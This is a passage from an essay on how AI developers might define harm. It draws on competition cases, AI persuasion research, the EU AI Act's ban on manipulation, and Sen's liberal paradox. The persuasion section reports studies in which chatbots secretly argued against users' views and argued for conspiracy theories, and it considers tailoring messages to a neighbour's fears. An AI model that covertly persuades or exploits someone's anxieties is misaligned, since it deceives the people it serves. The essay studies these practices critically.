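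The question is then whether the winner used fair means, however much the loser lost. Nearly everyone accepts Mill's short list of unfair means, which are force, fraud and treachery. But he lists them because allowing them is against the general interest, and other tactics might be against it too. He also thought that such conflicts often arise from bad social institutions, though some would arise under any institutions. Someone who believes that nobody's livelihood should depend on beating a neighbour could agree with Mill about fair play and still object to the competition itself.

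### Why the loss can't be the test

In *The Incompleteness of the Harm Principle*, the American legal scholar Richard Epstein (2013) replied to the journalist Jason Pontin, who had proposed that "harm" should cover physical and commercial injury but not offence. Epstein agreed about offence but thought that "commercial injury" covered very different things. A business has a good claim against someone who lies about it or takes its trade secrets, but not against a rival who wins its customers with a better product at a lower price. Epstein says this loss of customers is "surely real, as is offense", but that the law must give nobody a claim for it, because otherwise firms would use the law to shut out competitors and form cartels.

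His reason is that everyone does better in the long run if each person gives up such claims. That is a good argument for competition in general, but it concerns the overall result. An owner who has to close after thirty years and can't find other work may well lose more than he ever gains from cheaper coffee. He would need some further reason to accept the rule, for instance that he benefited from it when he opened.

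The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in his 1894 essay *Privilege, Malice, and Intent* that whether the law should let someone cause a loss is a question of policy. People usually have to pay for damage they cause on purpose. Yet the law lets someone open a shop in a village that can support only one, even if they expect and intend to ruin the deserving widow who already has a shop there. The newcomer has a privilege, which is a permission to cause a loss that would otherwise give the loser a claim. Holmes thought judges were reluctant to admit that granting a privilege was a policy choice, so they pretended to deduce their decisions from empty maxims, such as the old one that people should use what is theirs without injuring others. That maxim is close to the harm limit, and Holmes thought it taught nothing but "a benevolent yearning".

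A liberal can fairly reply that the policy is mostly uncontroversial, since hardly anyone defends fraud or force, but some of the cases that shaped the law involved neither.

### A shipping ring and a news agency

In the 1880s a group of shipowners formed a league to control the transport of tea from certain Chinese ports and to drive out competitors, including the Mogul Steamship Company. The members cut their prices and offered rebates to merchants who used only the league's ships. Mogul sued them for conspiracy. According to Casebriefs, a website for law students, the resulting rule is that competition, "however severe and egotistical", gives the loser no claim unless it involves dishonesty, intimidation or similar illegality.

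In 1889 the English Court of Appeal ruled against Mogul by two judges to one in *Mogul Steamship Company Limited v McGregor Gow and Co*. Lord Justice Bowen, in the majority, said no trader could justify damaging another's business by fraud or misrepresentation, but found nothing of that kind here. Lord Esher dissented. According to an 1889 newspaper report, *Shipping Case*, he thought every trader was entitled to the free course of trade and the ring had gone beyond the limits of fair competition.

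The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed in 1891 that Mogul had no right to sue. But *Mogul Steamship Co Ltd v McGregor, Gow and Co* records that most of its judges thought no court would have enforced the league's agreement against a member that wanted to leave. An AI developer has a similar option, because an assistant that declines to help with a plan is more like a court that declines to enforce a contract than a state that bans one. A developer could therefore refuse to help design a cartel without deciding that the cartel harmed anybody.

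Under Britain's Competition Act 1998, a league like this would now be illegal. Mogul would lose as much money today as it did then, so the size of its loss can't explain why the law changed. Economic research can help people choose between the two rules by showing whether such leagues raise prices, but it can't settle how much weight to give to customers, rival firms and the freedom to make agreements. Judges set the earlier rule and elected representatives in Parliament voted for the later one, but each rule bound everyone in the trade while it lasted.

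The U.S. Supreme Court split three ways over a different tactic in *International News Service v. The Associated Press* (1918). The two agencies competed to supply news to papers across the United States. International News Service (INS) took news that the Associated Press (AP) had gathered and sent it to its own customers. INS got the stories from public bulletins and from newspapers it bought. Some of its customers could print the news at least as early as AP's members further west.

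Justice Pitney, writing for the majority, held that this was unfair. As Casebriefs summarizes his opinion, AP published its news for readers to use, not for competitors to sell, so INS was diverting profits that AP had earned. Justice Holmes (1918), in *INS v. AP*, disagreed that the value of the news made it AP's property. He wrote that property is "a creation of law", and that people may intentionally destroy many valuable things without paying for them. He objected only to the implied falsehood that INS had gathered the news itself, and would have let INS publish at once if it credited AP, or some hours later if it did not. Justice Brandeis (1918) stressed that INS had obtained the news lawfully. He argued that anyone who follows a pioneer into a new market also profits from the pioneer's work, and that the law encourages this. He thought that if news agencies needed a new right, a legislature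 should create it, because it could investigate the consequences.

The justices disagreed about whether competitors owe each other respect for their work, only honesty, or only what existing law required. They also disagreed about who should decide this. They did not disagree about what INS had done or whether it cost AP money.

### Ana's advertising plan

Suppose Ana's assistant suggests five ways to win customers from the other café. She could publish an honest price comparison, sell coffee below cost for a month, or check the owner's website each morning and offer his daily special an hour before he does. She could also pay his cook for a list of his suppliers' prices, or post fake reviews.

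The price comparison is plainly fair, and the invented reviews are fraud. Mill would call paying the cook treachery, and Epstein would count it as a violation of trade secrets. The cheap coffee is harder to judge. Mill's list doesn't mention it, and the *Mogul* decision allowed much worse. Modern competition law mainly restricts low prices when a dominant firm uses them to exclude rivals, and a small café is not dominant. Still, many people in a small town would think it a shabby way to put a neighbour out of business.

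Copying the special resembles what INS did. Pitney's reasoning counts against it, because Ana would be profiting from the owner's work while it was still fresh. Holmes would probably object only if she claimed the idea as her own, and Brandeis would tell the owner to expect imitation. An assistant also makes copying much easier, since nobody has to spend the morning watching a rival's website. A rule that allowed copying when it took effort may work less well in a town where every café can do it in seconds.

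A developer could take most of these answers from existing law and common opinion, and would have to choose only in the harder cases. The same choice has to apply to both cafés, because if each assistant followed its own user's idea of fair play, the user with lower standards would have the advantage and the other would be under pressure to lower theirs.

Epstein also notes that Mill's principle doesn't address monopolies such as railways, which the common law required to serve everyone at reasonable and non-discriminatory rates. A company that supplied the only good assistant in town would raise the same kind of question if it helped Ana with her plan and refused to help her rival, even if every advertisement it wrote for her was honest.

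### Winning a vote

Holmes and Brandeis also compared free speech to a market in which ideas compete for acceptance. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Collaboration and Competition in Information and News During Antitrust's Formative Era* points out that they were thinking about business competition and free speech at the same time, and discusses the AP case as an example. If the comparison holds, the neighbours who want the street open have no more right to other people's votes than a café has to its customers. They have a right to a fair vote, but people also disagree about what makes a vote fair.

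The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed in 1972 that some harms can never help to justify a legal restriction on expression. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on *A Theory of Freedom of Expression*, what he called the Millian Principle covers both the harm people suffer by coming to hold false beliefs and the harm that results when expression leads people to think an act worth doing and they do it. If the street closes because Ana convinced a majority that it should, her opponents' loss is of the second kind. Scanlon argued that a government is legitimate only if citizens can accept its authority while still regarding themselves as the ones who decide what to believe and how to act.

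In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) later called his appeal to autonomy a mistake because it was "implausibly broad". A general rule that the state can't protect people from false beliefs would make it hard to justify laws against false advertising. He still accepts the principle for public debate about how people are to govern themselves. People have an important interest in making up their own minds about politics, and a government that could suppress political claims for being false would threaten that interest. Laws against false advertising may not threaten it, and may even help people decide.

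On this view, the state may punish Ana for inventing a story about rats in the other café's kitchen but not for inventing traffic figures for the street. The false figures could do more damage, for example if the vote cut a shop off from its deliveries, but the state has to tolerate them because it might misuse the power to stop them.

That reason doesn't clearly apply to an AI company. An assistant that refuses to write false traffic figures gives the government no new power, and Ana can still type them herself. However, if a few companies' assistants wrote most political messages, their rules about what was true would come closer to the kind of control Scanlon feared. His principle also distinguishes giving people reasons from giving them means. Ana gives her neighbours reasons to vote for closing the street, but the assistant gives Ana a means of reaching them, so the principle doesn't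 obviously protect its help. Still, a developer that refused to help because her arguments might convince the neighbours would be relying on the kind of harm that Scanlon excluded.

### How persuasive AI is

Worries about AI and elections often start from evidence that AI is persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

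| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

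The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it writes. It wrote about 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human, it only tied with the coached debaters. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

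Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that few people outside a paid study will spend 15 minutes in a text conversation with someone trying to change their mind.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to use one of two chatbots for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had an openly persuasive conversation. The secret arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no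 question about the policy. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. The result fits *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), which found no evidence of AI persuasion working outside experiments. But the chatbot in the Velez study could argue only when its user raised the subject, so the 1-point effect may partly reflect a lack of opportunity. A campaign that could choose when to raise its subject might do better.

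### Effect size and wrongness

Most people would probably consider the eight weeks of secret argument more harmful than the open conversation, even though the open conversation moved opinions about twenty times as far. Someone in an openly persuasive conversation knows what is going on and can argue back or leave. The other participants were relying on a chatbot for everyday help and did not know it was working against their opinions.

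Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. The secret chatbot is hard to classify this way because it gave people reasons they could have rejected, but they couldn't inspect its purpose.

It is unclear how much knowing the purpose would change people's response. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less if they learn that it is trying to, even though 95.7% of its claims scored as accurate. *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied conversations meant to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, found no detectable difference when participants knew in advance. But hiding the purpose could be wrong even if it changed no one's opinion. A financial adviser who conceals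 a commission has treated a client badly even if the client would have bought the fund anyway.

How much a message changes people's minds is an equally poor guide to whether it is honest. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. The AI changed beliefs substantially in both directions, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and that people could hardly tell when an AI was saying something false. However, when Costello and colleagues told the AI to give only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies. So a developer can require honesty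 without first measuring how much each message changes people's minds.

Whether Ana's messages change the result of the vote is also partly luck. Suppose 400 people vote on closing her street, and without her messages 198 would vote to close it and 202 to keep it open. If she changes the minds of 1 in 100, four people switch sides and the street closes by 202 to 198. If only 60 people had wanted it closed, she could win over 84 more and still lose by 144 to 256. Judged by the result, only the first campaign did damage, even though the second changed 21 times as many minds.

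The size of a tactic's effect does matter when deciding whether a rule against it is worth having. A company might reasonably tolerate a slightly unfair tactic that hardly works, since a rule against it would also block some fair messages. But a tactic that works on millions of people at once can change who holds power.

Public reaction doesn't settle which tactics are wrong either. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the United States and Britain rated political outreach as less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom when it tried to persuade them. A definition of harm based on these ratings would count against ordinary canvassing, which democracies depend on.

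### Undue influence

A campaign can be honest and open but still seem unfair because one side has much more capacity to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that AI could concentrate influence because the companies, campaigns and governments with the most money could buy the best systems. Even if everybody had the same system, its developer could tilt the contest by deciding which positions it would argue for. They add that cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and local activists against richer opponents. Ana looks more like one of the activists, since she would otherwise have to knock on doors by herself.

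Scanlon's principle leaves room for this concern. According to the MIT notes, he would allow governments to restrict expression to distribute access to it fairly or to protect other political rights, but not to prevent people from being persuaded. In 2011 he also described audiences' interest in being free from "noise" that makes it harder to decide what to think. If every neighbour's assistant sent tailored messages to every other neighbour, the people on the street might find it harder to make up their minds, even if each message were honest.

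Democracies disagree about whether to limit political spending. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government may not limit what corporations spend independently on political speech in elections for office. President Barack Obama objected that the ruling would help powerful interests "drown out the voices of everyday Americans". Britain caps what parties and candidates may spend. People who agree on how many votes money changes can still disagree about whether citizens are entitled to roughly equal influence. Obama's objection also fits awkwardly into a limit on harm to third parties, because each extra advertisement does little to any one voter. His objection concerns the contest as a whole, which an assistant dealing with one user's request can't easily see.

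### The European Union's ban on manipulation

The European Union wrote one answer into law in its AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member governments adopted in 2024. The act bans certain manipulative uses of AI, and the ban took effect in February 2025. According to the text published by the software company INNOQ, it covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, causing them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

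*Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that the conditions for a prohibition must all be met at once. The last condition is that the decision causes somebody significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An explanatory passage in the AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, mentions in particular serious effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests.

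The rule therefore combines a test of means with a test of harm, and both rely on terms that people can dispute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and that Parliament sought to add manipulation and deception. It also concludes that the ban can apply even if nobody meant to manipulate anyone, and the Act's text does cover effects as well as objectives. Somebody then has to decide when persuasion becomes manipulation, and the Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* devote a section to this.

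The harm condition could put the secret chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested outside the ban. Its purpose was hidden, which looks like deception, and it was meant to change people's opinions. But someone who ends up with a different opinion on an economic policy probably hasn't suffered the kind of harm the Act mentions, or even made a decision. A court might read "significant harm" more broadly, since the Act's list of harms is not complete. On a narrow reading, the ban would cover chatbots that trick people out of their savings but not their votes.

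### Ana's messages to her neighbours

If Ana's messages are honest and carry her name, none of these standards clearly condemns them, even if they win the vote. Scanlon would not count her opponents' loss as a reason to stop her, and the AI Act would prohibit the messages only if they involved both a manipulative technique and significant harm. If she sent them under ten invented names, she would be deceiving her neighbours about how many people agreed with her, which Mill's test would count as fraud. Scanlon's would still make it hard for the state to punish her merely because voters came to believe something false, but a developer could refuse to help without raising the same danger.

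Tailoring honest messages to each neighbour is a harder case. Researchers disagree about how well it works. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), one study found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects. Even if tailoring works, it can be decent, as when a considerate canvasser talks to a parent about road safety and to a shopkeeper about deliveries.

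But suppose the assistant learns that one neighbour has been anxious since a burglary, and writes to her only about an increase in thefts from parked cars. The message is true, and she can check the figures. She might feel grateful for the information, or she might feel that Ana had used her fear to get a vote. Simon's distinction doesn't settle the case, because Ana gave the neighbour a reason she can inspect, but chose it because the neighbour is less able than others to weigh it calmly. The assistant accepts one view of what neighbours owe each other in a campaign if it writes the message, and a different view if it refuses.

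## Sen's liberal paradox and the choice of who decides what

Most liberals would give each person a private sphere of choices that they alone make, such as whether Ana keeps seeing her brother or how each neighbour votes. A developer could base a harm limit on these spheres by letting users have any output that stays inside their own. Nobody would then need to add up preferences to decide whether Ana may send her letter. But economists who study collective decisions have shown that private spheres can conflict with what everybody wants, and that somebody still has to decide what each sphere contains.

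### Prude, Lewd and one book

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) began from the complaint that majority rule is illiberal. If you want pink walls, he argued, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer white. Whether you sleep on your back or your belly should also be up to you, whatever the majority prefers. Sen stated a very weak version of this idea and asked whether any rule for turning people's preferences into a social choice could meet three conditions.

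- The rule works whatever preferences people have.
- It respects the Pareto principle, so if everyone prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher.
- At least two people each have the last word on one pair of options. If you have the last word on pink or white walls and you prefer pink, society ranks pink above white.

No rule meets all three conditions. Sen's example uses a single copy of D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which a London jury cleared of obscenity in 1960. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd be corrupted by it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, and thinks it would be a waste if nobody did.

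| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The contradiction takes three steps.

1. Between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, only Prude's own reading is at stake. He has the last word, so society ranks nobody reading above Prude reading.
2. Between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd has the last word, so society ranks Lewd reading above nobody reading.
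3. Both men prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading, so by the Pareto principle society does too.

Prude reading therefore beats Lewd reading, which beats nobody reading, which beats Prude reading. Whichever option society picks, another one beats it. The proof assumes less than Arrow's theorem does, because it requires society only to find an option that no other beats, not to rank all the options consistently.

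Sen blamed the Pareto principle. As Chang recounts, he called it unacceptable "as a universal rule", though he granted that there is something very central in the idea that a community can't reject what all its members prefer. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell drew the opposite lesson from a related result. They argued that anyone who values fairness for its own sake must sometimes favour a rule that makes everybody worse off, and concluded that society should consider only people's welfare.

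Chang thinks we can keep both rights and the Pareto principle if people can waive their rights. Rights then protect only those who want to invoke them. Prude and Lewd could agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd will not, since both prefer this to Lewd reading it. Pedro Schwartz made a similar argument about property in a column for Econlib, an economics website. If Lewd owns the only copy, he can sell it unread to Prude, who will pay a high price to lock it away. If Prude owns it, he might sell it to Lewd to raise money for his charities.

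These are good answers for two people who can strike a deal. But the terms depend on who starts with which right, since Lewd collects the money if the book is his and pays it if the book is Prude's.

Another way to resolve the conflict is to ignore what each man wants the other to read, as in Dworkin's proposal to leave out external preferences. Prude doesn't want to read the book and Lewd does, so Lewd reads it. This solution rests on the same liberal principles as before, and someone who thinks Prude is right to worry about Lewd's soul won't accept it.

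### Liberty as an empty box

The economists Hillinger and Lapham objected that Sen had misunderstood liberalism. They thought that once one person's choices affect other people's welfare, there is no general presumption that the person should be left free. On their view, Lewd's reading is not a private matter, because it distresses Prude.

Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, pointed out that freedom would then extend only to actions that nobody else opposes. Liberals would have nothing to say about minority rights or privacy, and would ask for nothing that the Pareto principle didn't already require. Sen called this version of liberalism an "empty box".

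A harm limit that counted every loss of welfare as harm would be just as empty, because it would again give the affected person a veto. Sen's reply shows that such a limit doesn't even describe what liberals believe. People who want the limit to protect unpopular choices have to say that some real distress doesn't count as harm.

Sen's theorem can't settle which distress shouldn't count as harm, because its proof gives Lewd the final say over what he reads and so assumes that Prude's dismay is no reason to stop him. Someone who considered that dismay a harm would give Lewd a smaller private sphere, and the contradiction might then never arise.

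### Rights as permitted moves

Later economists asked where these spheres come from. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, separate the questions of what form rights take, whether people can exercise them together, and who receives which rights to begin with. They say Sen never addressed the last question, presumably because he was interested in the conflict between liberty and the Pareto principle.

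Much of this work builds on a 1974 remark by the philosopher Robert Nozick. On Sen's account, a right is a constraint on how society ranks options. Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura argued in 1992 that a right is better understood as a set of moves that someone may make in a game. The rules, which economists call a game form, list everyone's permitted moves and the result of each combination, but not the players' preferences.

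Under the obvious rules for the book, each man may read it or leave it. Prude leaves it, Lewd reads it, and both would have preferred Prude to read it instead. Describing rights as moves therefore doesn't remove the paradox, and Suzumura and Yoshihara note that proponents of this approach never claimed it did. It does show clearly how much the outcome depends on the choice of rules. Their example is a train compartment with one smoker and one non-smoker. The smoker most wants to smoke after the other has left, but would rather smoke in company than not at all. The non-smoker most wants both of them to stay with no smoking, but would rather leave than sit in the smoke.

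| Rule | What the smoker may do | What the non-smoker may do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free smoking | Smoke or not | Stay, or leave if the other smokes | The smoker smokes and the non-smoker leaves |
| Clean air | Smoke only with permission | Give or refuse permission | Nobody smokes and both stay |

The passengers and their wishes are the same in both rows. The railway company decides who gets their way when it chooses the rule.

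Ana's cartoon has the same structure. Under one rule, she may post it and believers may block her page. Under another, she may post it only if they agree. A developer that classifies the cartoon as harmful adopts something close to the second rule, while one that classifies it as harmless adopts the first. A developer can't avoid this choice by promising to respect everyone's rights, because the two rules give people different rights.

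Sen made much the same point in a 1992 reply that Suzumura and Yoshihara quote: "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'." He thought the important question was how society decides which moves to permit.

### Choosing the rules

Suzumura and Yoshihara treat that question as a collective choice with two stages. In the first, people judge and debate different systems of rights until the debate has to stop and society combines their judgments into a decision. In the second, people use the rights they have received. They may care about the rules as well as the results. Arrow had noted, for example, that someone might prefer to reach a given distribution of goods through the market rather than through government rationing.

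Arrow's problem then returns in the first stage. Suzumura and Yoshihara assume that people are self-interested, in that they prefer the result they personally like better when the rules are the same, and prefer rules that give them more power when the result is the same. Even with judgments limited in this way, any procedure that meets conditions close to Arrow's follows one person's choice of rules.

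Suzumura and Yoshihara stress that a well-designed procedure solves the problem only if people value their liberty. Suppose that everyone, with at most one exception, refuses to accept any system that leaves them with no power, whatever results it would bring. Then a non-dictatorial procedure exists that always picks a system in which each person can rule out at least one result. For any preferences people might have, the chosen system has at least one stable result that they couldn't all improve on. It can't guarantee this for every stable result, because Bezalel Peleg had already shown that to be impossible even when only two people have any power.

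They also prove a stronger theorem about rules that suit every possible set of preferences, which society can therefore announce before it knows what people will want. AI developers are in that position, since they write their rules long before they see the requests. This proof assumes that people judge systems of rights without regard to the results, which few people do.

These theorems guarantee each person some power but don't settle which power. In the train, both smoking rules give each passenger a way to rule something out, so versions of both are eligible. The choice between them depends entirely on how the two passengers judge the rules, which Suzumura and Yoshihara say the procedure's design can't control. A developer therefore can't use a theorem about fair procedures to determine whether the cartoon does harm.

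The two-stage model also does not prove that the definition of harm must come from aggregation. It assumes that society combines people's judgments in the first stage, and its results concern whether society can do so well. In the example that opens the paper, a company picks the smoking rule, and the passengers' rights are just as real as if they had voted. The model supports aggregation only for someone who already thinks that everyone affected should share in choosing the rules.

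A response to Sen in the tradition of Mill applies the Pareto principle at a similarly early stage, when society chooses a whole code of justice and rights. Individuals may also apply the principle to choices that comply with the code, but nobody applies it directly to who reads the book. The response also distinguishes a right from the way its holder uses it. Lewd has a right to decide what he reads, which is different from a right to have society rank his reading the book above his not reading it. So if the code lets each man choose his own reading, the fact that both would have preferred another result gives society no reason to overrule either.

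This seems right about ordinary life. We don't reopen the question of who may read what whenever two busybodies would both prefer a different outcome. But the choice of a code is itself collective, and the Pareto principle settles it only when everyone prefers the same code. It wouldn't settle a disagreement between Ana, who wants a code that permits mockery of religion, and a believer who wants one that protects what is sacred. A follower of Mill would look for the code that best serves people's permanent interests, which requires an argument about what those interests are. A vote might get the answer wrong.

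### When nobody else's welfare changes

Another approach replaces private spheres with a condition on welfare. In *The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference*, Mariotti and Veneziani (2017) start from Mill's idea that society should not penalize people for changes in their situation that don't affect others. They prove that any social decision rule that respects unanimity and a general principle of non-interference must be dictatorial.

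The force of the result depends on what non-interference means. Lombardi, Miyagishima and Veneziani (2014) define it formally in *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Harm Principle*. Suppose society strictly prefers option A to option B, and then one person's welfare falls under both options, or rises under both, while everyone else's welfare under each option stays the same. If that person strictly prefers A, society may not switch to strictly preferring B, though it may become indifferent between them.

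"Not affecting others" therefore means that everyone else's welfare is the same under both options. If welfare includes feelings, a neighbour's pity is enough to stop the principle from applying. The principle also applies regardless of why the person's welfare changed, so it covers bad luck as well as choices.

An example with two invented people, Rosa and Paul, shows why such a modest condition causes problems. Society has to choose between a flat tax and a progressive one, and the numbers measure how well off each person would be under each tax.

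| | Flat tax | Progressive tax |
|---|---|---|
| To begin with | Rosa 10, Paul 1 | Rosa 6, Paul 4 |
| If Rosa's house burns down | Rosa 3, Paul 1 | Rosa 2, Paul 4 |
| If instead Paul wins a prize | Rosa 10, Paul 7 | Rosa 6, Paul 8 |

Assume that society is impartial, so it cares how many people are at each level of welfare but not who they are. Suppose it prefers the flat tax before the fire. After the fire, the flat tax gives one person 3 and the other 1, while the progressive tax gives one 4 and the other 2. An impartial society that respects the Pareto principle must now prefer the progressive tax. But Rosa has suffered a loss that left Paul's welfare unchanged, and she still prefers the flat tax, so under non-interference society must not switch. This contradiction shows that society can't have preferred the flat tax before the fire.

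Now suppose society began by preferring the progressive tax. After Paul's prize, the flat tax gives 10 and 7 and the progressive tax gives 8 and 6, so society must switch to the flat tax. But Paul still prefers the progressive tax, so non-interference forbids this switch too. Society must therefore have been indifferent at the start.

Society can't be indifferent either, because the same reasoning would make it indifferent between the progressive tax and a better flat tax that gives Rosa 11 and Paul 2. It would then have to be indifferent between the two flat taxes, though Rosa and Paul both prefer the better one. So no impartial rule works. Mariotti and Veneziani's theorem is more general because it doesn't assume impartiality, and it leaves only rules that follow one person's preferences.

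Lombardi and colleagues conclude that there can't be any "protected sphere" for individuals, even when nobody else is affected. This is too strong if a protected sphere means a set of choices. The theorem concerns how society ranks distributions of welfare after someone's welfare changes. A society could let everyone choose their own books, religion and company while ranking tax systems in a way that sometimes violates non-interference. The result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank every outcome by welfare without ever counting people's own losses and gains against them. It doesn't apply to a definition of harm based on rights or needs, because welfare numbers don't include information about who owns what or who wronged whom.

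### A harm principle that favours the worst off

Lombardi and colleagues escape the impossibility by keeping only half of the condition. Their Weak Harm Principle applies when the person's welfare has fallen under both options but not when it has risen. They think this captures the most intuitive part of Mill's view, because if society turned against someone who had already suffered a loss, it would be punishing them. In the example, only the argument from Rosa's fire still applies, so society can't prefer the flat tax to begin with but can prefer the progressive one.

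The principle rules out adding up welfare. By that method, the flat tax wins 11 to 10 before the fire and loses 4 to 6 after it, so society would turn against Rosa because of her misfortune. Ranking options by how well off the worst-off person is avoids this. The progressive tax then wins in every row except the last, where the worst-off person gets 7 under the flat tax and 6 under the progressive tax.

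The Weak Harm Principle leads to a rule called leximin when combined with impartiality and a strong version of the Pareto principle, under which society prefers an option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Leximin compares the worst-off people under each option and, if they are equally well off, compares the next worst off, and so on. Maximin, which looks only at the worst off, follows from impartiality, the Weak Harm Principle and two other conditions. One is the ordinary Pareto principle, which applies only when an option is better for everyone, and the other is that society's ranking must not jump when welfare changes very slightly. Rawls defended a principle of this kind. Lombardi and colleagues extend both results to an endless series of generations, where the Weak Harm Principle is easier to picture because some decisions affect only the people alive at the time.

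*The contradiction of classical liberalism and libertarianism* (LSE Business Review, 2017), a popular account of the work, says that anyone who accepts non-interference and unanimity must also accept redistribution, including progressive taxes and the welfare state. It adds that classical liberals who want to avoid this conclusion while keeping unanimity must reconsider Mill's harm principle.

Libertarians can also reject impartiality between levels of welfare, or deny that society should rank distributions of welfare at all. Impartiality means that it makes no difference whether Rosa has 10 and Paul 1 or the other way round, but a libertarian will say that it matters a great deal if Paul got his 10 by robbing Rosa. It also takes further evidence to show that any particular tax makes the worst off better off.

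The result still matters for measuring harm by welfare in AI systems. Richens and colleagues' formula compares a person's outcome with a default, and a developer who applied it to many people would have to decide how to combine their losses. Adding them up would violate even the Weak Harm Principle. Under leximin, the assessment of Ana's advertising plan would depend partly on whether she or the other café owner was worse off to start with. Either method is defensible, but each relies on a view about distributive justice, and people who disagree about taxes will disagree about that too.

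### Sen's theorem and the training of AI

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra 2023) was an early attempt to apply Sen's theorem to training chatbots on people's judgments. Mishra concludes that no democratic method can let more than one of the people who train a model build in their private ethical preferences, whatever the others prefer. On this account, any such model will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

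The example meant to show this fails. A and B judge three things a model might say about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not fascist, or that the matter is complicated. From best to worst, A ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and B ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra argues that respecting individual choices puts "complicated" above "fascist" and "not fascist" above "complicated", which clashes with the Pareto principle.

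There is no clash with the Pareto principle here. Both people prefer "complicated" to "fascist", so the principle supports that part of the ranking. It doesn't apply to "fascist" and "not fascist", because they disagree about that pair. The order "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist" satisfies every condition. To get Sen's cycle, B would have to rank "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and "complicated" last, which is a strange order for someone who thinks the party isn't fascist.

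A deeper difficulty is that what a shared model tells everyone about a party is not private to A or B, so it is unclear why either should decide it. Whether Lewd reads a book, by contrast, is plausibly within Lewd's private sphere. Sen proved only that no rule succeeds for every possible set of preferences, so a rule may still work for the preferences a particular group actually has. His result therefore does not show that every model must be misaligned with every user.

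Mishra draws two practical conclusions. Developers should disclose how they combine people's judgments, which is good advice whether or not Sen's theorem applies, and they should build models for particular groups with shared values. Personalization extends the second idea to individual users, where Sen's theorem does apply. Suppose Prude's assistant never shows him racy novels, and Lewd's assistant reads them to him. Each man has the assistant he asked for, yet both would prefer that Prude had to listen and Lewd did not. Few people would see this as a reason to change either assistant, but anyone who leaves Lewd's alone has decided that Lewd's listening does not harm Prude.

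## How far people disagree about what is harmful

Anyone who leaves Lewd's assistant alone has judged that Prude's dismay is not a harm. How controversial such judgments are depends on the argument's sixth premise, that people with different values would choose different standards. If nearly everyone agreed about what is harmful, a common standard would still express values, but hardly anyone would object to those values. Researchers can study how far people agree by asking them what they consider harmful.

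### A hundred people rate 150 requests

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 requests to an AI assistant. Existing safety datasets consist mostly of obvious cases, so the researchers set out to collect doubtful ones. They took 5,692 requests from a safety benchmark and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write 11 versions of each, from completely harmless to plainly harmful.

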